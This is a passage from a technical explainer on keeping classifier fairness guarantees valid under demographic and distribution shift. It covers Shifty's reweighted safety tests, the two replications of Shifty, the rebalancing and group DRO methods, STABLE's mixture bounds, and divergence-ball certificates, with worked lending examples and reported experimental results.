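The search may consider thousands of candidates, and each needs its own maximisation over Q. These maximisations can be approximate because the guarantee doesn't depend on them, although a poor approximation may lead to more NSF results.

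### Where the intervals come from

Official population projections are one source for these bounds, but they describe residents, and loan applicants may have a different mix of groups. Unexpected events can also make the projections wrong. Barrainkua and colleagues cite the European Union, where refugee crises and internal migration have significantly changed the non-native population.

A projection's high and low scenarios don't necessarily come with a probability. If the lender treats them as certain bounds, the guarantee depends on the true mix falling between them. If the interval has a 10% chance of missing the true mix and the safety test uses δ = 0.05, the overall chance of returning a bad model could be as high as 15%.

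The lender can also estimate the mix from new applications. It only needs to know where the applicants live, so it doesn't have to wait years to learn who repays. It uses part of δ, called γ here, for a confidence interval on region 2's share and the remaining δ − γ for the safety test. Shifty can return a bad model only if the interval misses the true mix or the test's bound at the true mix is too low. The probabilities of these two errors add up to at most δ.

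Suppose 500 of 1,000 new applicants come from region 2. With γ = 0.01, the interval for region 2's share runs from about 46% to 54%. The candidate that flags 10% and 23% failed at a share of 60%, but its highest upper bound over this interval is 0.197, even with only 0.04 left for the safety test. Shifty therefore returns it. With more than two groups, the lender has to divide γ among their intervals.

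This calculation treats the new applicants as a random sample of the people who will apply later. If a new branch in region 2 attracts a rush of applications in its first month, the interval may be narrow but centred on the wrong share.

### When the true mix falls outside Q

If the true mix lies outside Q, the guarantee no longer applies, although the model may still satisfy the constraint. The candidate that flags 10% and 18% satisfies it at any mix. A model that flags 10% and 35% has a rate of exactly 0.20 when region 2's share is 40%. If the lender had set 40% as the upper limit and the share rose to 60%, the rate would be 0.25. In this example, the rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point the share exceeds the limit.

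A lender that has kept the group bounds Mₜ can check a new mix by recomputing Σₜ qₜMₜ. It doesn't need another safety test, because all of the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If the sum is positive, the old data no longer support using the model, though its true rate may still be acceptable. This check covers only changes in the proportions. If the applicants within a region change, the bounds may be wrong, and the lender needs a set of possible distributions instead of a set of mixes.

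## How the reweighted tests performed in experiments

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets in which they simulated the shift. Adult, from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), contains US census records on 48,842 people. The classifier predicts whether a person has a high income, and the constraints compare racial groups while the balance of the sexes changes. The other dataset contains Brazilian student records from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS). There the classifier predicts success at university, and the constraints compare men and women while the racial mix changes.

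The experiments covered five definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equalized odds, disparate impact, equal opportunity, and predictive equality. Disparate impact limits the ratio of two groups' shares of positive predictions. Equal opportunity compares only true-positive rates, and predictive equality compares only false-positive rates.

For each setting, Giguere and colleagues ran 25 trials with δ = 0.05. The algorithm learned from the old population, and the team checked the returned model on a population resampled to the new proportions. A trial counted as a failure if the model violated the constraint on the resampled population. The baselines included an ordinary Seldonian algorithm, whose safety test uses unweighted data, and fairness methods that offer no high-confidence guarantee.

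### The size of the shifts

One of the two simulated shifts is much harder than the other. The effective sample sizes below assume that the event the constraint covers is equally common in all groups, and that the other racial groups in the UFRGS data shrink proportionally.

| Dataset | Group that changes | Old share | New share | Weight for this group | Weight for everyone else | Effective sample size |
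|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | One sex | 0.324 | 0.150 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 88% of n |
| UFRGS | One race | 0.006 | 0.300 | 50 | 0.70 | 6% of n |

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size by about an eighth in the Adult data. In the UFRGS data, the reduction is almost total because a group of about 260 students has to represent 30% of the new population. The check on the returned model has the same weakness, since the same students make up that 30% however the data are resampled.

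### Failures and NSF

Giguere and colleagues reported that Shifty's guarantee held after known and bounded shifts, while existing methods returned models that became unfair. But for some constraints on the UFRGS data, Shifty returned NSF in most trials. Those trials count as successes, so a low failure rate there is weak evidence that the test can identify a fair model.

The size of the weights explains much of these results. Suppose the constraint limits the gap between men's and women's shares of positive predictions to 5 percentage points. Half of the students are women, and the classifier gives a positive prediction to exactly half of the men and half of the women in every racial group. This classifier has no gap at any racial mix, but it passes the test only if there are enough held-out students to bring the margin below 5 points.

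The next table shows roughly how many samples the test needs if the observed gap is zero and δ = 0.05 is split equally between the confidence intervals for the two rates. When the shift is bounded, the model must pass at every allowed mix of groups, including the one where the rare group has its largest share.

| Largest share allowed for the rare group | Its weight at that share | Effective sample size | Held-out students needed |
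|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (no shift) | 1 | 100% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 8 | 75% | 6,600 |
| 10% | 17 | 40% | 16,000 |
| 20% | 33 | 14% | 55,000 |
| 30% | 50 | 6% | 121,000 |

The dataset has 43,303 students, and candidate selection must use some of them. With an upper limit of 20% or 30%, even this perfectly fair model would normally get NSF. Loosening the constraint to 15 points cuts the number of students needed to a ninth, or about 13,000 at a share of 30%. Whether Shifty returns a model therefore depends heavily on how wide the user makes the intervals and how strict the constraint is.

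The number of trials also limits how precisely the experiments can estimate failure rates. An algorithm that never fails in 25 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at that confidence would take 59 trials without a failure. An algorithm with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would have more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least twice in 25 trials, for an observed rate of 8% or more. Consistent results across many settings strengthen the evidence, but settings where the algorithm mostly returns NSF add little.

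Accuracy matters too, because a useless model can pass some of these tests. A classifier that gives everyone a negative prediction satisfies demographic parity, and its weighted observations are all zero, so the t-test adds no margin. It would also be right about the roughly three-quarters of people in Adult who have incomes of $50,000 or less, so a model with 75% accuracy on Adult does no better than this classifier.

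### What the simulation builds in

Resampling changes how many people come from each group but draws them from the same records. Shifty's main assumption is therefore true by construction, because the features, labels and fairness attribute keep the same distribution within each group, apart from sampling noise.

Unlike a real lender, the researchers running the simulation choose the new proportions, so they can give Shifty the exact mix or intervals that are certain to contain it.

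The experiments are still a useful check on the statistics. The t bound is approximate, Shifty estimates parts of the weights from data, and the numerical search for the worst mix can miss the maximum, so any of these could have pushed the failure rate above δ even though the assumptions held. But a low failure rate in these trials is not evidence that real groups stay the same while their proportions change.

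### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the Shifty experiments using the original code with small adjustments. They published the replication in ReScience C and presented it at NeurIPS 2023. Their results were close to the originals and supported the claim that Shifty reliably provides its fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data.

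That accuracy claim is hard to test with the original design because, as Buchner and colleagues point out, Shifty and the baselines used different kinds of classifier and different optimisation methods. If Shifty's model is less accurate, the cause could be the safety test or a weaker search for a candidate. The original code searched only with CMA-ES, which repeatedly generates random variations on its best models so far. CMA-ES doesn't need gradients, so in principle it can work with many kinds of model, but it takes more time, computing power and data than the usual training methods. The team therefore doubted that Shifty works with as many kinds of model in practice as it does in theory.

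The original paper showed its results only in figures, which made exact comparison hard, so Buchner and colleagues released their raw numbers. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. Running the original experiments took 80 hours, and measuring the failure rate precisely would take much longer because it needs many more trials.

A separate team's results were more favourable to Shifty on accuracy but less favourable on NSF. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, repeated the experiments for demographic parity and disparate impact and added a new dataset and a different classifier. According to the notes published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model, and its accuracy was about 3% lower than that of the other fairness methods. They did not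 find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning NSF as the training data grow.

A 3% loss in accuracy is consistent with both teams' findings, because Agafonov and colleagues tested whether the loss is minor, while Buchner and colleagues tested whether there is any loss. The size of the loss can vary, and Taturyan and colleagues later measured accuracy up to 0.3 lower than with ordinary training on the Adult dataset.

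The finding on NSF matches what the calculation above would predict for the UFRGS shift. More data eventually help a model that satisfies the constraint by a margin, but the number of students needed can exceed the number in the dataset. No amount of data makes a model exactly at the limit likely to pass.

### Rebalancing the training data

Shifty applies its guarantee after choosing a candidate. Another approach is to change the training data to resemble the new population and train a fair model on them. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed such a method in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* and compared it with Shifty.

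They study changes in the link between the label and the protected group, measured by

c = Pr(Y = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | S = 0).

Like label shift, such a change can break demographic parity even when it makes the groups more alike. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women are actual positives, so c = 0.2. A classifier has true- and false-positive rates of 80% and 20% for men, and of 92% and 32% for women, so it gives a positive prediction to 56% of each sex. If the proportions of actual positives change to 55% and 45%, c falls to 0.1, and the classifier gives a positive prediction to 53% of men and 59% of women because it still corrects for the larger gap.

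The method divides the training data into four classes, one for each combination of label and group. It looks for new class proportions that produce the expected value of c, or a value within a given range, while staying as close as possible to the original proportions. It then resamples the data to match the new proportions and passes the resampled data to any existing fair-training algorithm.

Roh and colleagues compared three ways of using FairBatch, an algorithm that adjusts how often each group appears in training batches. They ran it alone, with Shifty selecting among models trained on the original data, and on rebalanced data. The datasets were a synthetic one with 2,000 training examples and COMPAS, which contains 5,278 records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. In the test data, c was half its training value. The researchers gave Shifty the exact test distribution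 and gave the rebalancing method the exact value of c.

Each cell below gives accuracy, then unfairness, averaged over five random seeds. Unfairness is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. When the constraint covers both demographic parity and equalized odds, unfairness is the larger of the two disparities.

| Method | Synthetic, parity only | COMPAS, parity only | Synthetic, both constraints | COMPAS, both constraints |
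|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch alone | 0.821 / 0.048 | 0.647 / 0.038 | 0.849 / 0.091 | 0.650 / 0.187 |
| FairBatch with Shifty | 0.838 / 0.024 | 0.647 / 0.029 | 0.844 / 0.063 | 0.649 / 0.162 |
| FairBatch on rebalanced data | 0.836 / 0.003 | 0.648 / 0.027 | 0.852 / 0.058 | 0.657 / 0.130 |

Rebalancing gave the fairest model in all four cases, at similar or slightly higher accuracy. Its advantage over Shifty is large for parity on the synthetic data but only 0.002 for parity on COMPAS. Roh and colleagues attribute the advantage to training, because Shifty could choose only among models trained on the old data. This setup omits part of the original Shifty algorithm, which already uses the new proportions in its candidate search.

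As in Shifty's own experiments, resampling within fixed classes created the shift. Roh and colleagues also tested a natural shift, although without Shifty, by training on Adult, which dates from the 1990s, and testing on census data from the 2010s, in which the features had changed too. From 1,000 of the newer records they estimated c as 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. Rebalancing cut FairBatch's unfairness from 0.128 to 0.068 and raised its accuracy from 0.643 to 0.694. On a resampled version of Adult, the same method had reached an unfairness of 0.008. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the higher unfairness under the natural shift is a reason not to expect results from resampled data to carry over to real change.

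The method has no safety test and always returns a model. Its algorithm includes a confidence level, but this applies only to the estimate of c. Even if that estimate is exactly right, nothing limits the probability that the trained model violates the constraint. An average unfairness of 0.003 over five runs doesn't bound that probability. Estimating c also requires labels from the new population, which Shifty does not need.

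A lender who has the labels can use both methods, rebalancing one part of the data for training and keeping the rest for the reweighted safety test. A better candidate would be more likely to pass, but the held-out data would still need to include enough people from the group that is about to grow.

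## Training a model to be insensitive to group proportions

A lender with no forecast of the regional mix can look for a model that satisfies the constraint at every mix. If the constraint limits a single rate to at most τ, the model must meet that limit in each region separately. The deployed rate is a weighted average of the regional rates, so it is at most τ whenever all of them are. If one regional rate is above τ, the constraint fails when everyone comes from that region.

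The safety test then becomes one test per region. A candidate must pass them all, so each test can use the full δ, as in the test over Q. Testing each region separately requires more data. The candidate that flags 10% and 18% is acceptable in both regions, but at the observed rate of 18% in region 2, the lender would need about 1,000 women from that region, instead of 300, to bring the upper bound down to 0.20.

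A limit on the gap between two rates needs a stricter condition, because treating women and men identically within each region doesn't rule out an overall gap. If all the rates, for both women and men in every region, are within 5 percentage points of one another, the overall gap can't exceed 5 points, however women and men are distributed across the regions.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

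These tests can reject a bad candidate, but the lender still has to find a good one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model with this aim. If Lₜ(θ) is the average loss of model θ in group t, the objective is

min over θ of [max over q of Σₜ qₜLₜ(θ)],

where q can be any mix. The sum is linear in q, so its maximum occurs when one group has the whole population. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss of the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same objective to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, since doctors may order different tests in future.

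In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues developed a training algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model using the new weights. They proved that, for convex losses, the error after N steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one against land. The groups in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, are defined by hair colour and sex. Those in MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, are defined by the answer and whether words such as "never" appear. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

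| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Giving each group equal weight worked almost as well as group DRO on the image data but failed on MultiNLI. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is no easier than solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist for neural networks.

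The results in the table also depend on regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every group in the training data but only 41.1% on the worst group in the test data. A network that makes almost no training errors has nearly minimised both objectives, so the choice between them hardly matters. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ordinary training 37.8%.

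Low training loss in every group therefore doesn't remove the need to check each group on held-out data. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap for every training method. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the choice of training method changed the worst group's coverage by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, and by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

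### The prediction rate as a straight line

Group DRO controls loss, not how often each group receives a positive prediction. If 60% of one group and 30% of another repay their loans, a perfect classifier has no loss in either group but a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points.

STABLE, the method of Taturyan and colleagues, controls the prediction rate directly. It deals with two groups defined by the protected attribute, so S and T are the same. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that receive a positive prediction, and let π be group 1's share of the population. If nothing changes within the groups, the overall rate is

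P(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

This is a straight line in π, and the size of its slope is the demographic parity gap, so the line is flat for a classifier with perfect parity. In Taturyan and colleagues' example, the rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so P(π) = 0.8 − 0.4π. The overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as group 1's share of the population grows from 0 to 1.

Equal opportunity works the same way, with the true-positive rate in place of P and group 1's share of the actual positives in place of π.

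The gap itself doesn't depend on π, so an ordinary fairness constraint already controls the slope. STABLE also controls the line's height, by keeping the rate close to a target t. The user chooses a range of possible shares and a probability distribution over it, and the model must satisfy

E[(P(π) − t)²] ≤ κ,

where κ is a budget for squared deviations. The left-hand side equals

(r₁ − r₀)² · Var(π) + (E[P(π)] − t)²,

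so one limit covers both slope and height. Suppose π is uniform between 0.02 and 0.98, which makes its variance 0.0768. For the classifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and a target of 0.6, the first term is 0.0123 and the second is zero. Lowering the target to 0.5 adds 0.01. To guarantee a parity gap of at most 0.05, the user would set κ to 0.00019, which also keeps the average rate within 0.014 of the target.

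### Building the mixture

STABLE builds its model by combining many simpler ones:

1. Draw K values of π and train a classifier for each, reweighting the data to give group 1 that share.
2. Draw m more values of π, one from each of m equal slices of the range, and use importance weights to estimate every classifier's prediction rate at each value.
3. Choose non-negative mixing weights α₁, …, α_K that sum to 1. They should minimise the weighted average of the classifiers' losses while keeping the mixture's estimated rates close enough to t.
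4. Return the weighted average of the classifiers' outputs.

Mixing works because it also averages the lines. A classifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.4 in the two groups has a slope of −0.4, and one with rates of 0.5 and 0.7 has a slope of 0.2. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the slopes cancel and the rate is 0.6 in both groups. The rates average this way only if the user treats the mixture's output as the probability of a positive prediction, rather than predicting positive whenever the output is above 0.5.

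Let A be the table of estimated rates, with a row for each value of π and a column for each classifier. The constraint in step 3 is

‖Aα − t·1‖₂ ≤ √(mκ),

where 1 is a column of ones and the left-hand side is the length of the vector of deviations from t. Minimising a linear function under a limit of this kind is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. The average of the classifiers' losses is only an upper bound on the mixture's own loss, so the solution may not be the most accurate mixture.

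Taturyan and colleagues add two constant classifiers, one always positive and one always negative. Mixing these two gives a constant rate of t, so the program always has a solution, though the resulting model may be useless. In most experiments they also add 20 classifiers trained on data with some labels flipped, which provide a wider range of slopes. Without these, the program often had to rely on the constant classifiers to flatten the line. Under demographic parity, adding them prevented a collapse in accuracy on Adult but reduced accuracy on COMPAS at the tightest budgets.

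### The deployment bound

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the chosen distribution of π. Taturyan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every π in the range at once:

|P(π) − t| ≤ (√κ + εₙ + √εₘ) · (1 + |π − μ|/σ).

The term εₙ is the sampling error from n people and shrinks like 1/√n. It is proportional to the largest importance weight, so a rare group makes it larger. The term εₘ comes from checking only m values of π and shrinks like 1/m^1.5. The value δ is the sum of the error probabilities allowed for these two terms.

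The proof requires each group's share to be bounded away from zero, both in the data and in the chosen range. It treats the shares in the data as known and assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed. It also requires the data for steps 2 and 3 to be independent of the data used to train the classifiers, although the published pseudocode uses one sample for everything. Further assumptions about the loss and how well the classifiers learn are needed only for a separate bound on accuracy.

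The bound can be very loose at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the mixture is chosen using data on 30,000 people, a third of them in group 1, and the other settings match those for demographic parity on Adult: 52 classifiers, 60 values of π and a range of 2% to 98%. With δ = 0.05 and a budget that corresponds to a parity gap of 0.01, the rate could be up to 0.25 from its target when the groups are equal in size and up to 0.68 from it at either end of the range. Most of this looseness comes from using only 60 values of π. The user can use more values without collecting more data, and with 10,000 the figures fall to 0.11 and 0.30.

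### Results on three datasets

In the experiments, the rates stayed much closer to their targets. Taturyan and colleagues compared STABLE with unconstrained training, training under a standard fairness constraint, and post-processing, which adjusts a model's predictions after training. They set the target, t, to the unconstrained model's average prediction or, for equal opportunity, to the average of its true-positive rates in the two groups. Their main new measure, the deployment gap, is the largest distance between the rate and t.

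On Adult and COMPAS, they simulated the shift by reweighting the test data, up to populations with only one group. STABLE had the smallest deployment gap in every setting, averaged over 10 random seeds. This is partly because STABLE aims at t, unlike the standard methods, and because they tuned its range of π to reduce this gap.

The effect on accuracy varied. On COMPAS, STABLE gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the constrained and post-processed models. On Adult, all these methods had accuracies within 0.005 of one another under equal opportunity, but under demographic parity STABLE lost more accuracy than the others when the parity gap had to be small. Taturyan and colleagues attribute this loss to the extra limit on the rate's level, which rules out some otherwise fair models, and to the approximate loss in step 3. Accuracy also depended on the target t. On Adult,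 it was highest when t was near the unconstrained model's own rate and fell to that of a constant classifier at extreme targets.

The third experiment used ACS Income, a dataset from the 2018 American Community Survey. The team trained on 80,000 people from California and tested on 11 other states, whose populations were 68% to 95% White. Each cell in the table below gives the result for demographic parity, then for equal opportunity. Accuracy and the gap between groups are averages over the states, and the deployment gap is for the worst state.

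| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 0.751 / 0.751 | 0.122 / 0.081 | 0.032 / 0.060 |
| Fairness constraint | 0.760 / 0.763 | 0.079 / 0.036 | 0.055 / 0.142 |
| Post-processing | 0.753 / 0.754 | 0.040 / 0.057 | 0.069 / 0.112 |
| STABLE | 0.764 / 0.765 | 0.052 / 0.022 | 0.015 / 0.030 |
| STABLE with a DRO objective | 0.758 / 0.765 | 0.048 / 0.022 | 0.036 / 0.042 |
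| Shifty | 0.651 / 0.640 | 0.006 / 0.003 | 0.403 / 0.605 |

STABLE had the smallest deployment gap and was at least as accurate as the other methods. But its parity gap was 0.052, more than five times the budget of 0.01, in a test where people within each group also differed between states.

The version with a DRO objective keeps STABLE's classifiers but chooses the mixture differently. It takes the worst weighted loss over the values of π, after subtracting a penalty for values far from the training share, then adds a multiple of the gap between groups and minimises the total. This follows SA-DRO (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) but doesn't fully reproduce it. Its line was about as flat as STABLE's across the states but further from t, so STABLE's advantage in the deployment gap came from controlling the line's height.

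### How the guarantee differs from Shifty's

Shifty had the smallest gap between groups on ACS Income, but its accuracy was about 0.1 lower and its prediction rate was far from the target. A model that gives almost everyone the same prediction would produce this pattern. On COMPAS, Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 0.5.

Taturyan and colleagues discarded the runs in which Shifty returned NSF, which were as many as 5 of the 10 runs at some budgets on Adult and COMPAS, but only one of 60 on ACS Income. Shifty's averages therefore include only models that passed its safety test, and some cover half as many runs as the other methods' averages. Taturyan and colleagues also set a Shifty parameter called α to 0.25 without explaining what it controls. If it is the error probability, the test was much more lenient than at the usual 0.05.

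The comparison also evaluates Shifty against a target it was not given. With Shifty, the user specifies a constraint and a range of mixes, and the algorithm either certifies a model at confidence 1 − δ or returns NSF. STABLE needs no forecast and always returns a model, but it doesn't test that model against a limit the user chooses. Its theorem bounds how far the rate might be from t, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

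A lender could get a tighter guarantee by testing STABLE's final model on fresh data. Suppose the overall rate must stay between 0.55 and 0.65 whatever the group proportions. The lender needs an upper and a lower bound on each group's rate, all within those limits, and can again compute each bound at the full δ. If the observed rates are 0.60 and δ is 0.05, about 260 held-out people from each group are enough. The theorem requires far more because it covers every mixture the program might have chosen, rather than one finished model and two groups.

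Both the theorem and this test still depend on the distribution within each group staying the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst group when the kinds of bird within the minority group of Waterbirds changed. On CelebA, a similar change cut the worst-group accuracy of one of the strongest methods by about 35%.

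## Distance-based ambiguity sets: allowing changes within groups

A lender who expects applicants to change within regions, but can't say how, can require the constraint to hold for every population that is close enough to the old one. Let P be the distribution that supplied the held-out data, here for women who would repay, and let D(Q, P) be the distance from P to another distribution Q. The ambiguity set is then a ball around P,

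{Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ},

where ρ is the radius. The safety test returns a model only if the constraint holds, with confidence 1 − δ, throughout this ball. If the deployment population lies inside it, the guarantee applies whether the change came from the regional mix, applicants' incomes or both.

### Three distances

Let w be the importance weight for moving from P to Q. Three common distances are:

- **Total variation:** sup |Q(A) − P(A)| over all events A, the largest change in the probability of any event.
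- **Chi-squared divergence:** E_P[(w − 1)²], the variance of the importance weights.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:** E_Q[ln w], the average logarithm of the weights in the new population.

When the regional mix moves from 70/30 to 40/60, the weights are 0.571 and 2.0. The total variation is 0.30, the chi-squared divergence is 0.7 × 0.429² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.43, and the KL divergence is 0.19. The chi-squared divergence also determines how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which falls to about n/(1 + 0.43), again 70% of n.

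Chi-squared and KL divergence are infinite if Q includes cases that never occur under P, which *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes as the main limitation of KL. Balls defined by either divergence therefore only reweight the kinds of applicant already present. A total variation ball also allows a fraction ρ of the population to be unlike anyone in the old data.

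### The worst case in each ball

Suppose H is 1 if the classifier flags a woman and 0 otherwise, and let p be its mean under P.

The event H = 1 has probability p under P, so if Q is within total variation distance ρ of P, the event's probability under Q is at most p + ρ. Moving probability ρ from unflagged women to flagged ones reaches this limit, so the worst-case rate is p + ρ, capped at 1.

For chi-squared divergence, the weights average to 1 under P, so

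E_Q[H] − p = E_P[(w − 1)(H − p)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of E_P[(w − 1)²] · E_P[(H − p)²]. The first factor is at most ρ and the second is p(1 − p), which gives a worst-case rate of

p + √(ρ · p(1 − p)).

A distribution reaches this rate by giving all flagged women one weight and all unflagged women another. The formula holds up to ρ = (1 − p)/p, where the rate reaches 1.

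For KL divergence, pick any λ > 0 and let P_λ be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to e^(H/λ). Writing out the definitions gives

KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖P_λ) = E_Q[H]/λ − ln E_P[e^(H/λ)].

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(Q‖P_λ) leaves an upper bound on E_Q[H] for every λ. The smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case:

sup E_Q[H] = inf over λ > 0 of [λρ + λ ln E_P[e^(H/λ)]].

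This is called the dual form. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, and it also works for outcomes that aren't 0 or 1. For a 0–1 outcome, the answer is the rate v above p that solves

v ln(v/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − p)) = ρ,

or 1 if ρ is too large for a solution to exist.

### Adding sampling error

The lender doesn't know p, but an ordinary safety test provides an upper bound on it that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. All three worst-case rates increase with p, so the lender can substitute the bound for p in the formula and return the model if the result is at most τ. One correct bound on p makes the certificate correct throughout the ball, so the lender again doesn't have to divide δ.

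The candidate that flags 10% of women in region 1 and 30% in region 2 has a rate of 0.16 in the old population. With 1,000 held-out women and δ = 0.05, the t bound on that rate is 0.179. The table shows the guarantee each ball gives when its radius is just large enough to include the shift to 40/60. In the last row, only the regional mix can change.

| Allowed changes | Radius | Worst-case rate if p is known | Worst-case rate with sampling error |
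|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ball | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| KL ball | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Regional mix only | Up to 60% from region 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

### Why the balls certify so little

The true deployed rate is 0.22, about half the bound the balls give. The balls also contain populations in which the regional mix changes little or not at all. Suppose the mix stays at 70/30, but the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 40% in region 1 and from 30% to 60% in region 2. The total variation is again 0.30, and the overall rate is 0.46.

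In the worst case for the chi-squared ball, region 2's share rises only from 30% to 37.5%. Most of the increase in the overall rate comes from changes within the regions, where the rates rise to 28% and 60%. If the same ball allowed only changes in the mix of regions, region 2's share could reach 60% and the worst-case overall rate would be 22%.

More data can't close this gap. With a total variation radius of 0.30, even a classifier that flags nobody has a certified false-positive rate of 0.30, so no model can meet the limit of 0.20. With the chi-squared ball, a classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05 or less in the old population to meet the same limit.

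The effect of a given radius also depends on which population it describes. If the radius applies to all applicants and only a third of them are women who would repay, a change of 0.04 in total variation could fall entirely on these women. Their false-positive rate could then rise by 0.04 × 3, or 12 percentage points.

Taturyan and colleagues similarly argue that their method allows a meaningful deployment guarantee because it focuses on group proportions. But a lender who restricts the set this way has to be right about which changes to leave out.

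### Transfer bounds for covariate and label shift

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, used a separate distance for each protected group and bounded how much a fairness gap could grow. For demographic parity between two groups under covariate shift, they proved that

new gap ≤ old gap + Σₛ √(βₛ(1 − βₛ) · χ²ₛ),

where βₛ is the share of group s that receives a positive prediction in the old population, and χ²ₛ is the chi-squared divergence between the group's new and old feature distributions. Each term is the chi-squared formula above, applied to one group. The terms add up because one group's rate may rise while the other's falls.

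Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to half of the women and half of the men, and each group's features shift by a chi-squared divergence of 0.04. Each rate can move by at most √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10, so the gap can grow from zero to 0.20. If both rates start at 5%, each can rise by only about 0.04. The bound holds however the labels change, because demographic parity depends only on predictions.

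Equalized odds is harder to handle under covariate shift, since a change in the features also changes who the actual positives are. Chen and colleagues give a theorem only for equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that compares true-positive rates. If each group's true-positive rate must stay between a lower and an upper limit, the gap between groups can't exceed the largest difference those limits allow. They derive such limits geometrically for one distance, but the derivation doesn't require probabilities to be nonnegative, so the limits can be wider than necessary.

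Label shift leaves equalized odds unchanged. For demographic parity between two groups, the bound becomes

new gap ≤ old gap + Σₛ Bₛ · |TPRₛ − FPRₛ|,

where Bₛ is the largest allowed change in group s's proportion of actual positives, and TPRₛ and FPRₛ are its true- and false-positive rates. The bound is too cautious when both groups' proportions move in the same direction, since it ignores direction. It also grows as the classifier gets better at telling positives from negatives.

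Chen and colleagues compared these bounds with real shifts in about 1.6 million US census survey records from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were women and men. A statistical test suggested that differences between states were mostly in the features, while changes over time were mostly in the label. From 2014 to 2018, the label-shift bound stayed above the actual change in the parity gap and had the same order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift bound for parity was useful only for some classification thresholds. The tests used data from both sides of each shift, so they don't show how well someone could have chosen the bounds in advance.

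Asiaee and Aryan replace the assumed limit Bₛ with an estimate from new, unlabelled data. Because each group's true- and false-positive rates don't change, the user can calculate the group's proportion of actual positives from its share of positive predictions. If the rates are 80% and 10% and the classifier now gives a positive prediction to 38% of the group, the proportion of actual positives is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 40%. The user can then estimate the classifier's new error rate without waiting for outcomes. A lender checking only parity would just need to count the positive predictions in each group.

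### Certificates built from subpopulations

Kang, Li and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, divided the population by protected group and label. They used the Hellinger distance d, which runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies

d(P, Q)² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) dz.

If subpopulation i has share pᵢ in the old population and qᵢ in the new one, then Q is within distance ρ of P exactly when

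Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) · (1 − d(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)²) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the old and new distributions within the subpopulation. This equation separates changes in proportions from changes within subpopulations. When only the proportions can change, every d(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) is zero, and the certificate is the largest value of Σᵢ qᵢEᵢ that the distance allows, where Eᵢ is the average loss in subpopulation i. When anything can change, the method also bounds the new loss within each subpopulation, using the mean and variance of the old loss.

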